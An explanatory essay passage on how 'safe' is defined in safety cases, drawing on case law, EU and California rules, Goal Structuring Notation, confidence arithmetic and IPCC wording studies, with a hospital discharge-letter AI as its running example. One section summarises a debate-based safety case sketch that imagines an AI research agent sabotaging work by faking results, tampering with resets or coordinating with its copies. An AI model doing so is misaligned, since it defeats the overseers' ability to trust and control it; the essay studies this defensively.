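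This makes it difficult to choose the right evidence. The department cites research by Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. The department takes this to show that the cars do better than an average driver, but the Act's standard is a careful and competent driver. To compare the cars with that standard using crash statistics, researchers would first have to agree on which drivers are careful and competent, then find out how often those drivers crash.

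The aim of making the roads safer also leaves open whether to reduce crashes per mile or total crashes. If every car drove itself and crashed 20% less often per mile, but people travelled 30% further because journeys were easier, there would be 4% more crashes overall.

Defining the standard is also slow. In its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, the UK government planned for secondary legislation by the second half of 2027, three years after the Act. A proposed United Nations regulation would use the same comparison with a competent and careful driver and would require manufacturers to have a structured safety case.

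### What people are entitled to expect

Legislators can also define "safe" by the public's expectations instead of technical criteria. Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024, a product is defective if it does not provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that other laws require. The directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

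A court applying this test asks what the public at large is *entitled* to expect, which may differ from what a particular customer did expect. A patient's own assumption that discharge letters are always perfect, or that computers always get things wrong, would not decide the case. The court must consider, among other things, how the maker presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, whether it can keep learning after sale, and the specific needs of the people it is for.

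A supplier's statements about its product can therefore affect its liability. If a brochure describes the discharge-letter tool as "safe for busy wards", a court could consider that when deciding what level of safety people were entitled to expect. But the supplier could not escape liability just by listing everything that might go wrong, because the directive's preamble says that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Similarly, the definition of "safe" that a hospital chooses for its own safety case does not determine what its patients are entitled to.

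### AI rules that specify the risk

Recent rules for the most capable AI models mostly avoid defining "safe". California's SB 53, a law from 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" instead. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

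- expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

California's SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A regulator can check those statements against the law's definition of catastrophic risk. It would be much harder to show that "our model is safe" was false. The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case had to invent a threshold for severe harm, which the law's definition would have given them. But the definition is deliberately narrow, so a developer could comply fully with SB 53 without addressing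 wrong doses in discharge letters.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI focuses on the decision to accept a risk. Developers can sign it to help show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. For each large-scale risk, such as loss of control over a model, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on the model's capabilities. It must justify its criteria for acceptance, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. The developer still makes that judgement, but outsiders who see the criteria can criticise them.

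The code does use the word when it relaxes some requirements for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and it explains at some length what that phrase means.

### No vehicles in the park

Even a careful definition leaves some cases undecided. In 1958 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly applies to cars, but it is unclear whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases in which a judge has to choose. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he explained that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they would want in the cases they did not foresee.

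The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied that even the core depends on what the rule is for. He imagined patriots who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but someone who wanted the rule to keep the park quiet might not object to it.

A British regulation, cited in a judgment in *Baker*, defined "safe" machinery as posing no risk apart from one "reduced to a minimum". People still argued over what was safe, and in a 2003 case about the definition, Lord Hobhouse said that two people can legitimately disagree about whether a machine is safe, and that deciding this is not like deciding whether a bird is a sparrow or a sparrowhawk. Courts may also use a word's ordinary meaning to narrow an express definition, as the US Supreme Court did in *Bond v. United States* (2014).

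The hospital's main claim has a penumbra too. It applies when "a clinician checks each draft against the patient's record". Suppose a doctor asks a second AI model to compare the draft with the record, and reads only the differences it reports. Whoever wrote the condition may never have thought of this. Fuller's point about purpose applies here, so an author should state what a condition is for as well as what it requires. If the safety case explains that the clinician is there to catch mistakes the model is likely to miss, a reader can see that a second copy of the same model would be a poor substitute.

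### How a safety case differs from a case in court

A safety case differs from a trial in ways that affect how far its author can imitate a judge, even though the word "case" suggests a comparison.

A judge has the authority to settle what a word means. After the decision in *Baker*, employers and workers had to accept the majority's reading of the Factories Act, even if they agreed with Lord Kerr. Whoever writes a safety case can define "safe" in it, but a regulator can reject the definition as too weak.

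Courts also have precedents. Lord Mance could draw on more than a century of decisions about dangerous workplaces, going back to an 1897 case about a shuttle that flew out of a loom and injured a weaver. AI developers have no comparable precedents. Each can choose a new definition of "safe", and nobody makes them treat similar models alike. Regulators could gradually change this by publishing their reasons for accepting or rejecting safety cases.

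In court, each side also has a lawyer paid to find fault with the other side's reading. With a safety case, the organisation that wants to deploy the system chooses the definition, selects the evidence and writes the argument. A reviewer may object, but usually has less time and information.

Finally, a court hearing an injury claim knows what happened. The judges in *Baker* knew whose hearing had suffered and how loud the factory was, and they could leave other borderline cases undecided. The hospital has to decide in advance how to treat borderline letters, because by the time someone rules on one, a patient may already have taken the wrong dose. Hindsight can also mislead, and Lord Saville thought the dissenters had relied on it too much.

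The benzene decision is a closer parallel, because OSHA was trying to prevent harm not yet demonstrated at the existing limit. Much of the argument was about the burden of proof. Stevens and two colleagues held that OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, because whoever proposes a rule normally bears that burden. They noted that Congress sometimes reverses it, for example by requiring pesticide manufacturers to show that their products are safe. Under the EU directive, an injured person must normally prove the defect, but a court may presume it if the company withholds evidence, or if the defect is likely and the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

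The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. If nobody knows whether benzene is dangerous at 10 parts per million, workers will go on breathing it if OSHA must prove the danger, but not if the industry must prove that it is safe. A safety case should follow the rule for pesticides and put the burden on the developer, who is asking for permission and holds most of the evidence. Nobody has tested the hospital's system on the children's ward, so the hospital should not use it there, and a paediatrician who objects should not have to prove that it would harm a child.

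The burden of proof must still be possible to meet. Stevens objected that OSHA expected industry to prove, apparently "beyond a shadow of a doubt", that a safe level of benzene existed. A hospital that had to prove its letters harmless to that standard would never deploy the system, and some patients would keep waiting for letters that doctors had no time to write. A regulator should therefore also say how strong the proof must be, for example 95% confidence that fewer than one letter in 10,000 contains a serious error.

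The idea behind "reasonably practicable" also applies to AI systems. If the hospital has met its threshold but its software could easily flag any dose outside the normal range, the hospital should have to explain why it has not switched this on. Like the two employers who knew more than was in the noise code, a developer who has discovered a fault in its own model should not be able to rely on a standard that does not mention it.

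When a contract term is ambiguous, a court may read it against the side that drafted it. A reviewer can do the same with a safety case, since an interested party wrote that too. If it is unclear whether "serious error" includes a missing allergy, the reviewer can assume it does and check whether the evidence still supports the claim. The hospital tested only for wrong doses, so its claim would fail on that reading.

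## How context and assumptions enter the argument

The hospital's main claim depends on a clinician checking every letter, so its safety case has to record that condition. Safety engineers often draw their arguments as diagrams, where the condition could appear as a claim, an assumption or a note. Reviewers would treat each differently, even if the wording were identical.

### Drawing the argument

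A popular way to draw these diagrams is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) contains the current rules. Each claim, or *goal*, goes in a rectangle, with the main claim at the top and the claims that support it below. Circles at the bottom refer to evidence, such as test results. A parallelogram between two levels explains the reasoning, such as dealing with each hazard in turn. Arrows with solid heads connect a claim to its support.

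Arrows with hollow heads connect a claim to its background. A *context* element contains a statement or a reference to a document, such as the hospital's instructions for reviewing letters. An *assumption* is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported. A *justification* gives the author's reason for making a claim or arguing in a particular way.

An assumption or context element applies to the whole argument below it, while a justification applies to only one element. If the hospital assumes at the top of its diagram that clinicians check every letter, it need not repeat the assumption for the claims about doses, medicines and allergies. This keeps the diagram readable, but a pharmacist who reviews only the allergies branch may never see the assumption it depends on.

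SCSC warns authors not to use context elements to support a claim. If an author claims that a system fails less than once in a million years, the analysis behind that figure is evidence and belongs in a circle. The statement that no single fault can disable several parts at once belongs in an assumption element.

The guidance is less strict about the word "safe". Its running example is the claim "Press is acceptably safe to operate within CCC Whatford Plant". Context elements explain the press, its operation and the plant, but leave "acceptably safe" undefined because the argument below the claim is supposed to define it. The guidance's list of 14 vague words that always need a precise meaning includes "appropriate", "normal" and "timely", but not "safe".

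Defining "safe" as whatever the supporting argument establishes is a poor choice for a safety case that strangers will read, because no hazard that the author overlooked could then count against the claim. The hospital's argument covers only wrong doses, so "safe" would mean "rarely gives a wrong dose", and a missing allergy could not refute the claim.

### One note, several meanings

Context elements can be ambiguous even when authors use them to explain their terms. In *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, Graydon (2014) discusses a diagram from the first edition of the GSN standard. Its main claim is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate, and a note beside the claim reads "Control System Definition". The note could be an assertion that the system in operation matches the definition, which a reviewer would have to check. It could instead identify which system the claim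 is about, in which case it is neither true nor false. Or it could simply point to a document, in which case nobody can tell how it affects the conclusion, because readers could take anything from that document. Graydon adds that a reviewer might read a note about operating conditions as a limit on where the claim applies.

Suppose the hospital claims that "after clinical review, fewer than one letter in 10,000 contains a serious dosing error". It attaches the note "Clinical review: a clinician compares each draft with the patient's record".

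| Reading of the note | Effect on the conclusion | What a reviewer should check |
|---|---|---|
| It defines a term. | "Clinical review" now means a comparison with the record, and not a quick glance. | Whether the wording is clear. |
| It restricts the claim. | The conclusion covers only letters that a clinician has compared with the record. | Whether the hospital can stop other letters from going out. |
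| It asserts a fact. | The conclusion depends on what clinicians actually do. | Whether they do it. |

The first two readings overlap, because a strict definition also excludes some letters. The third is the most dangerous to miss. If clinicians skip half the checks, the hospital no longer has grounds for saying that the letters it sends are safe, even though the definition is still good and the restricted claim may still be true.

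Graydon imagines two people reviewing different parts of a large safety case. One takes a reference to the hazard list as an explanation of the term "hazard list" and sees nothing to check. The other assumes someone has already checked that the list is complete. The system could then go into service with a serious hazard that nobody has dealt with.

Published guidance supported both readings. The GSN standard did not allow authors to use context as support for claims. But in 2011 Graydon and three colleagues had proposed an extension in which an author who attached a hazard list as context was also claiming that the list was complete and correct.

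Graydon proposed using context elements only for definitions. Each would have the form "X : Y", where X is a phrase in the argument and Y is its meaning. Readers would judge the argument as if Y had replaced X throughout. Authors could not give a phrase two meanings in the same part of the argument, or define it in terms of itself. Anything that could be false would have to go elsewhere. In a reworked argument about an insulin pump, for example, the completeness of the hazard list became a separate claim that needed its own evidence.

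The hospital could follow this by keeping its definition of clinical review as context and adding the claim "clinicians carry out clinical review on every letter". Graydon also asked authors not to use terms whose plain meaning might mislead readers. Defining "safe" as "rarely gives a wrong dose" would have the right form but break this rule.

The proposal makes diagrams wordier, which Graydon accepted for the sake of clarity. Graydon had few published safety cases to try it on and did not test whether it helps reviewers. Draft text for OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, a standard that lets different software tools exchange safety cases, adopts the definition almost word for word. The 2021 GSN standard does not adopt it. That standard still allows context to define terms and limit a claim's scope, and adds that a contextual statement "makes an assertion". SCSC's *Relationship of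 GSN to SACM*, a guide to converting between the two formats, turns explanatory context into an "axiomatic" claim, which authors present as true without arguing for it. But on Graydon's account, a definition cannot be true or false. Until the formats agree, an author should state in words whether a note is a definition, a restriction or a fact.

### What 30,000 clean letters support

The hospital's argument depends most on deployed letters resembling the tested ones. Even if they do, the test can set only an upper limit on the rate of serious errors.

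Suppose that serious dosing errors occur at a rate *p* and that each letter is independent of the others. The chance of finding no errors in *n* letters is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find an upper limit for *p*, the hospital can ask how high the rate would have to be for a clean test to have had only a 5% chance of happening:

> (1 − *p*)^30,000 = 0.05
>
> *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30,000) ≈ 0.0001, or about one in 10,000

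The limit is approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By the exact calculation, a limit of one in 10,000 requires at least 29,956 clean letters.

If the true rate were above the limit, a clean test would have been less than 5% likely. Being 95% sure that the rate is below the limit is a slightly different claim, because it also depends on what the hospital believed before the test. Someone who began by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely would end up about 95% sure, so 0.95 is a reasonable figure to use here.

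The letters may not be independent, though. If 600 clinicians each reviewed 50 letters, a careless clinician could have let several errors through. In the extreme case, where each clinician's 50 letters are either all good or all bad, the test contains only 600 independent observations and the limit rises to about one in 200.

The calculation also does not show whether deployment will resemble the test, and small differences between the two matter. Suppose clinicians caught 99% of the model's wrong doses during the test. If they catch 98% in everyday use, twice as many wrong doses will get through, so a rate of one in 10,000 becomes one in 5,000.

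### Keeping the condition or absorbing it

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to treat an assumption A about a claim G. One is to keep the claim conditional, as "G, given A", which makes every claim that rests on it conditional on A too. The other is to combine confidence in A with confidence in G to find out how likely G is overall.

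In the hospital's case, G is the claim that fewer than one letter in 10,000 will contain a serious dosing error over the next year. A is the assumption that deployed letters resemble the tested ones, including in how carefully clinicians check them. In ordinary probability, the two combine like this:

> P(G) = P(G|A) × P(A) + P(G|not A) × P(not A)

P(G|A) is the probability of G if A is true, which is 0.95 after the clean test. Suppose that the hospital is 80% sure of A, and that if A is false, there is still a 30% chance that the error rate will stay low enough. Then:

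> P(G) = 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 + 0.06 = 0.82

The hospital can truthfully report either 0.95, which assumes that deployed letters resemble the tested ones, or 0.82, which does not. The medical director needs 0.82, because patients will receive the letters whether or not clinicians stay careful. An author who reports 0.95 should state that assumption every time, since a reader who misses it will be overconfident.

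The 0.8 and 0.3 are invented, and a real hospital would struggle to estimate them. The 0.3 determines how much the assumption matters. If it were 0.95 instead, whether A held would make no difference, and if it were 0, overall confidence would fall to 0.76. Herd and colleagues recommend a pessimistic figure when there is little data on what happens if an assumption fails.

Even with rough numbers, the calculation can help the hospital decide what to do next. Another 30,000 clean letters would raise P(G|A) to almost 1, but overall confidence would rise only to about 0.86, and more testing of the same kind could not raise it further. Suppose the hospital instead put deliberate mistakes into some drafts and found that busy clinicians still caught them. If that raised its confidence in A from 0.8 to 0.95, overall confidence would be about 0.92.

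Herd and colleagues do not use ordinary probabilities themselves. They use Subjective Logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, adding up to 1. This separates a hospital that has no idea whether its clinicians are careful from one that has watched them and found that half are, whereas a single probability of 0.5 could describe both. (One of their own examples labels total disbelief in an assumption as "full uncertainty", so the distinction is evidently easy to lose.)

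They also warn against discounting for the same assumption twice. Suppose the hospital has a second claim, about missing allergies, with the same probabilities, and that the two claims are independent once it is known whether A is true. Multiplying 0.82 by 0.82 gives 0.67 for both claims together, but this treats careless checking of doses and careless checking of allergies as independent, though both depend on A. Multiplying the probabilities separately for the cases where A is true and where it is false, then weighting each case by its probability, gives 0.95² × 0.8 + 0.3² × 0.2, or about 0.74.

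The conditional reading suits a supplier who has no control over the wards. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024) proposes building safety cases from "assume-guarantee contracts". A component's maker guarantees a property provided that the surroundings meet certain assumptions, and a separate argument shows that they do. The supplier of the letter-writing tool could guarantee an error rate for carefully reviewed letters, and the hospital could guarantee ten minutes for each review. Someone would then have to show that ten minutes is enough for the careful review that the supplier's guarantee assumes.

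Such a contract goes wrong if each side relies on the other. The supplier might assume that clinicians will review the letters carefully, while the hospital cuts review time because the supplier has guaranteed good letters. GSN forbids a claim from supporting itself, even indirectly, but nobody will notice the circularity if each organisation looks only at its own diagram.

Many safety engineers distrust calculations of this kind. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) concluded that the techniques needed more validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of such methods and one had a positive view. These doubts are a good reason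 not to approve the letters on the basis of a calculated 0.82. They are a weaker objection to comparing two options, such as testing more letters and checking on clinicians, as long as the answer does not depend on the exact figures.

### Writing down the missing premises

Barrett and colleagues also recommend checking the logic before calculating anything. They use a standard called Natural Language Deductivism, which is stricter than everyday argument but does not require a formal proof. Under this standard, every deductive step must be valid, meaning that the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. Every inductive step, such as an inference from a test to a general error rate, must reach a level of probability or credibility fixed in advance.

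For the deductive steps, they suggest using only two rules. From P and Q separately, one can infer "P and Q". From P and "if P then Q", one can infer Q. Few arguments fit these rules as first written, so the author has to add the missing premise, called a "side-claim".

Barrett and colleagues give the example of a developer who claims that it would take at most seven days after a new type of cyberattack to detect the attack and shut down the AI system involved. Three claims support this, about monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and carrying out an emergency shutdown. Even if all three are true, the whole process could take more than seven days if people waited between stages. Barrett and colleagues therefore add the side-claim that the stages follow one another without delay, which a reviewer can question.

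Evidence needs side-claims too. A successful rehearsal supports the claim about the shutdown only if it resembled a real emergency. Evidence that staff would not follow the procedure under pressure would raise a doubt about the argument. Such a doubt is called a *defeater*, and it can concern a claim, the evidence for it, or the inference from one to the other. A patient harmed by a wrong dose would be evidence against the hospital's claim. If the people marking the test had missed errors, the evidence would be unreliable. If clinicians now skim the letters, the test result may be accurate but no longer support a conclusion about deployment.

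With its missing premise about safety written in as line 4, the hospital's argument looks like this:

1. The hospital found no serious dosing errors in 30,000 reviewed letters.
2. Deployed letters resemble the tested ones.
3. So fewer than one deployed letter in 10,000 contains a serious dosing error.
4. If fewer than one deployed letter in 10,000 contains a serious dosing error, the system is safe for this use.
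5. So the system is safe for this use.

The step from lines 3 and 4 to line 5 is deductively valid, provided that "safe" means the same thing throughout. The step from lines 1 and 2 to line 3 is inductive. If the hospital requires 95% confidence throughout, the test just about meets that threshold, but the hospital's 80% confidence in line 2 does not. The argument therefore fails until the hospital finds better evidence that deployment resembles the test. In a GSN diagram, the author could have stated line 2 as an assumption and offered no evidence for it.

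Overall confidence in an argument can be low even when every step meets its threshold. The author treats the conclusion of each step that passes as true, and the remaining doubts can add up. Barrett and colleagues calculated that a fragment of a safety case with seven components needed about 99.3% confidence in each to give 95% overall. If the components were independent and each just reached 95%, overall confidence would be only about 70%. Their method therefore includes a later stage where reviewers consider the remaining doubts together.

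### When a small error rate is good enough

Line 4 of the hospital's argument goes from a low error rate to "safe". Whether that step is reasonable depends heavily on the setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, for example, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI agent, somewhat more capable than people, that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, such as by faking results. Developers train the agent by having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge and rewarding them according to the verdict. The developers hope that honesty will be the best strategy.

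The safety case rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps that fraction below a limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first three claims concern how often the agent makes mistakes. Only the fourth connects mistakes with harm, and it requires a *low-stakes* setting, in which a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. More precisely, if ρ is the most damage one decision can do and *k* is the number of decisions before the next round of training, ρ × *k* must be small compared with everything at stake.

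Buhl, Pfau and colleagues describe the setting of their sketch in detail to make this plausible. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It receives a question, works for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. A second AI system, trained in the same way, checks the paper in repeated debates, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Buhl and colleagues pessimistically assume that the agent will use each of its errors to do as much harm as it can. They then argue that sabotage would take some number of bad actions, *Z*, and that the agent could not take that many in one session.

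Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per session, and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being bad. If sabotage requires ten bad actions, the chance of sabotage in a session is about one in nine million. If it requires only one, the chance is 63%. The agent and its error rate are the same in both cases, but the agent could reasonably count as safe only in the first.

Assuming that bad actions are independent is optimistic when the agent may be trying to cause harm. An average of one bad action in 1,000 could also mean 999 perfect sessions followed by one in which every action is bad. The safety case therefore needs to limit the errors in each session as well as the average. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues note the related dangers that the agent might interfere with the reset, coordinate with copies of itself in other sessions, or become capable enough to do the same harm in fewer steps.

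In a high-stakes setting, the fourth claim fails by definition, because a few errors are enough to cause disaster. The third also fails, because developers cannot let the agent make a serious mistake and then train it to do better. Two of the four claims therefore depend on the low-stakes premise, and calling it background would hide this. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues argue for the premise explicitly as part of the fourth claim, although they still assume that the datacentre is secure. They do not think anyone could make the whole argument convincingly with the techniques available in 2025.

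Discharge letters are not low-stakes in this sense, because a single wrong dose can kill a patient, and the supplier could not undo that by retraining its model. The hospital has to catch the wrong dose before the letter goes out, so its safety case depends on the clinician's check as much as the research agent's depends on the sealed datacentre.

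## What a stated definition does to the inference

Suppose the hospital's safety case begins by defining "safe" to mean that fewer than one letter in 10,000 contains a serious dosing error. Before, the hospital needed the premise that a system with so few dosing errors is safe for this use, which a sceptical doctor could reject. That premise is now true by definition, so the hospital no longer has to defend it. The hospital must still show that deployed letters resemble the tested ones, but after that it can call the system safe.

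But the medical director has to decide whether to use the system, and that decision needs a new premise: *if the system is safe as defined, the hospital should deploy it.* The sceptical doctor can reject this premise for the same reasons as the old one, but missing allergies, however frequent, would no longer make the claim false.

| Objection | If nobody has defined "safe" | If "safe" means few serious dosing errors |
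|---|---|---|
| Clinicians will start to skim the letters. | The test may not represent deployment. | The same. |
| Some letters omit allergies. | The system may not be safe. | The system may be safe, but perhaps the hospital should not deploy it. |
| Some letters disclose another patient's diagnosis. | People may disagree about whether this is a matter of safety. | It is not a matter of safety, but it is still a reason not to deploy the system. |
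| One serious error in 10,000 letters is too many. | The system may not be safe. | The system may be safe, but the threshold is too lax. |

Stating the definition moves the gap in the argument from the step between the evidence and "safe" to the step between "safe" and deployment. The gap is just as large but easier to see, because the director now has to accept a written premise about deployment instead of a favourable word. The hospital can also see what work remains. Checking the doses in another 30,000 letters would strengthen the claim that the system is safe as defined, but would not help show that a system with few dosing errors is good enough to use.

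The new premise can fail even when the system easily meets the definition. Suppose the hospital sends 40,000 letters a year. The system makes a serious dosing error in one letter in 20,000 and doctors make one in 5,000, so switching to the system would cut these errors from eight a year to two. But the system leaves out an important allergy in one letter in 1,000 and doctors do so in one in 2,000, so these omissions would rise from 20 a year to 40. The system is safe as defined and better than the doctors at doses, but switching to it would add 14 serious errors a year.

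### One word, two meanings

An argument equivocates when it uses a word in one sense in a premise and in another sense in the conclusion, or in two senses in different premises. Each sentence can look true on its own. The hospital could easily argue like this:

1. A letter-writing system is safe if fewer than one of its letters in 10,000 contains a serious dosing error.
2. Fewer than one of this system's letters in 10,000 contains a serious dosing error.
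3. So this system is safe.
4. The hospital may use any safe system that saves doctors time.
5. This system saves doctors time.
6. So the hospital may use this system.

Line 3 establishes only that the system is safe in the sense defined in line 1. Line 4 sounds like common sense because most readers will take "safe" in its ordinary meaning, roughly that there is no danger worth mentioning. Under Graydon's rule for context elements, readers should be able to replace a term with its definition everywhere. Line 4 then becomes "The hospital may use any system that makes few serious dosing errors and saves doctors time." That would allow a system that emailed every letter to a newspaper, as long as it met those two conditions. If "safe" has its ordinary meaning throughout, line 4 is plausible but line 1 is false, so no single meaning of "safe" makes the whole argument work.

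To repair the argument, the hospital can leave the word out and say what it needs to be true:

1. Fewer than one of the system's letters in 10,000 contains a serious dosing error.
2. The system omits medicines and allergies, and discloses other patients' details, no more often than doctors do.
3. The hospital has looked for other ways in which the letters could cause serious harm, and found none that is more likely than with doctors' letters.
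4. The system saves doctors time.
5. The hospital may use any system of which lines 1 to 4 are true.
6. So the hospital may use this system.

The repaired argument is valid, but the hospital has established little of it. Its test supports line 1 but provides no evidence for lines 2 and 3. Line 5 is a judgement about acceptable risk, which a patient could reject while accepting all the figures.

Some real safety cases misuse language. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) had two reviewers look for bad reasoning in three safety cases: a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them, a preliminary study for the whole of European airspace, and a proposed store for radioactive waste in Switzerland. After comparing notes, the reviewers agreed on 45 fallacies. Ten were misuses of language, all in the two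 airspace cases. The reviewers examined two pages of the study of the whole airspace, whose top-level goal was "the airspace is safe", and found six of the ten there.

Those ten include ambiguity in general, so they do not show how common equivocation is, and three safety cases are a small sample. The reviewers' poor agreement is a more useful finding. In the case about vertical distance, the two reviewers each marked two passages as ambiguous, with none in common. If two people looking for ambiguity can miss what the other finds, an author who already knows what "safe" is supposed to mean will probably miss more.

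Greenwell and colleagues combined their findings with five general lists of fallacies to produce a list of 33 fallacies for safety engineers. The list separates equivocation from *ambiguity* and *vagueness*. In ordinary usage, a word is ambiguous if it has several meanings, and vague if it is unclear what its meaning covers. "Serious error" is vague because people disagree about whether a slightly high dose of a sedative counts as one. A more precise definition would settle that, but it would not stop somebody from using "safe" in two senses. To prevent that, the author also has to check every later use of the word against its definition.

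Some of those uses will be in other documents. The safety case might use "safe" consistently for 100 pages, and the hospital's newsletter might then announce that tests have shown the new letters are safe. A reviewer who reads only the safety case will find nothing wrong with it, but patients who read the newsletter will draw the conclusion that the safety case was worded to avoid.

### How far a definition can stray

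In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very advanced AI, published an extreme definition of "safe" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Soares, following the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, counts an AGI as safe if deploying it has at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

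Hardly anyone else would call an AGI safe just because it met this definition. At the definition's limit, the expected number of deaths is more than 500 million. Read literally, the definition also counts as safe an AGI that is certain to kill 900 million people, although Soares surely did not intend this.

Soares chose this threshold in the belief that current methods would almost certainly produce an AGI that kills everyone, so getting the risk down to 50% would be most of the work of reducing it. On this view, anyone who managed that with an AGI powerful enough to be useful could probably reduce the risk much further without much difficulty. The definition therefore marks a research milestone, and Soares did not offer it as a level of risk that a regulator should accept. Soares also disliked the label "AI safety", partly because people misunderstand it.

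The definition does no harm among researchers who know it. But if a developer put "this AGI is safe" at the top of a safety case and defined "safe" in an appendix, an official who missed the appendix could approve a system with a nearly even chance of killing a billion people. The argument itself would contain no equivocation, because the developer would have stated the definition and used it consistently. The official would introduce the equivocation by reading "safe" in the conclusion in its ordinary sense.

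### Do readers follow definitions?

Researchers have not tested this with "safe", but they have with words for probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines such words in a table in its reports. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes an experiment in which 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability that the report's authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant. One group saw only the sentences. Another could also open the table of definitions at any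 time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each probability word, either the panel's own or a narrower one within it.

The table helped only a little. Of the 67 people who could open it, 6% gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely above 90%, compared with 3% of those without it. More than a quarter of those with the table gave a range entirely below 90%. Requiring the whole range to lie above 90% is demanding, since a single low value puts a range partly outside the definition. On the easier measure of best estimates, 53% fell outside the definitions in the two groups whose sentences had no numbers, and 41% in the two groups whose sentences included them.

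Most errors were towards the middle of the scale. The median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33% when the sentence gave no numbers and 17% when it did, still above the defined limit of 10%. One of the three sentences with "very unlikely" also contained a "not", which may have confused some people, so the figures for that phrase could exaggerate the problem.

The pattern has held up in larger studies. *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, Por and Broomell, 2012) found it among the American public, and also found that putting numbers beside the words helped people whatever their ideology. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes an experiment with almost 11,000 responses from 24 countries, in 17 languages. One group received the table of definitions and the other saw numbers in every sentence. People's readings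 matched the panel's definitions 27% of the time with words alone and 40% with numbers, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. Fordham University reported that for the most extreme words, the rate of correct readings doubled when numbers were included.

So most readers departed from the definitions even when they could see the numbers. Some may have understood the words but disbelieved the scientists. The 2012 study found that people's interpretations varied with their ideology and their views on climate change, although the 2009 study found no consistent link. A patient who reads that fewer than one letter in 10,000 contains a serious error might likewise assume a higher figure because they don't trust the hospital, and a clearer definition would not change that.

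Readers follow a definition more often if it is close to what they already mean by the word. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, asked Americans what the four phrases meant to them and built new definitions from the answers. "Very likely" started at 65% or 75%, depending on the method, instead of the panel's 90%. They then compared both sets of definitions with the estimates of British and Australian readers. Between 41% and 50% of the estimates matched the new definitions, but only 25% to 27% matched the panel's, even though the readers had seen the panel's table and not the new one. The new ranges are wider, adding up to 100 percentage points across the four phrases compared with 87 for the panel's, but this explains only part of the difference.

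The IPCC could adopt definitions like these, although this means using the same phrase for probabilities of 75% and 99%. The hospital can't do the same with "safe", because some of its patients take the word to mean that nothing will go wrong. The hospital expects about four serious errors a year, so its claim would be false under that definition.

Definitions can also confuse people who read documents from several organisations. Ho and colleagues compared the probability words used by an American and a British intelligence body and found that the two bodies disagreed on every phrase. A forecast with a 17% chance of coming true was "very unlikely" in the American scheme and "unlikely" in the British one. Two AI developers who each define "safe" carefully, but differently, could create the same problem for a hospital that buys from both.

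A regulator with weeks to study a safety case should do better than volunteers who read isolated sentences. But clinicians and patients, like the volunteers, will see only a sentence or two, and probably without a button that opens the definitions. "Safe" may also be harder to redefine than "likely", because people take it to mean that they need not worry, which leaves them little reason to look for a definition in an appendix.

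### When judges look past a definition

Even when a statute defines a term, lawyers do not always set aside its ordinary meaning. The US Supreme Court case *Bond v. United States* (2014) concerned Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist who had discovered that her husband had fathered her closest friend's child. At least 24 times, she spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and door knob, hoping to give her a rash. The friend suffered one minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water.

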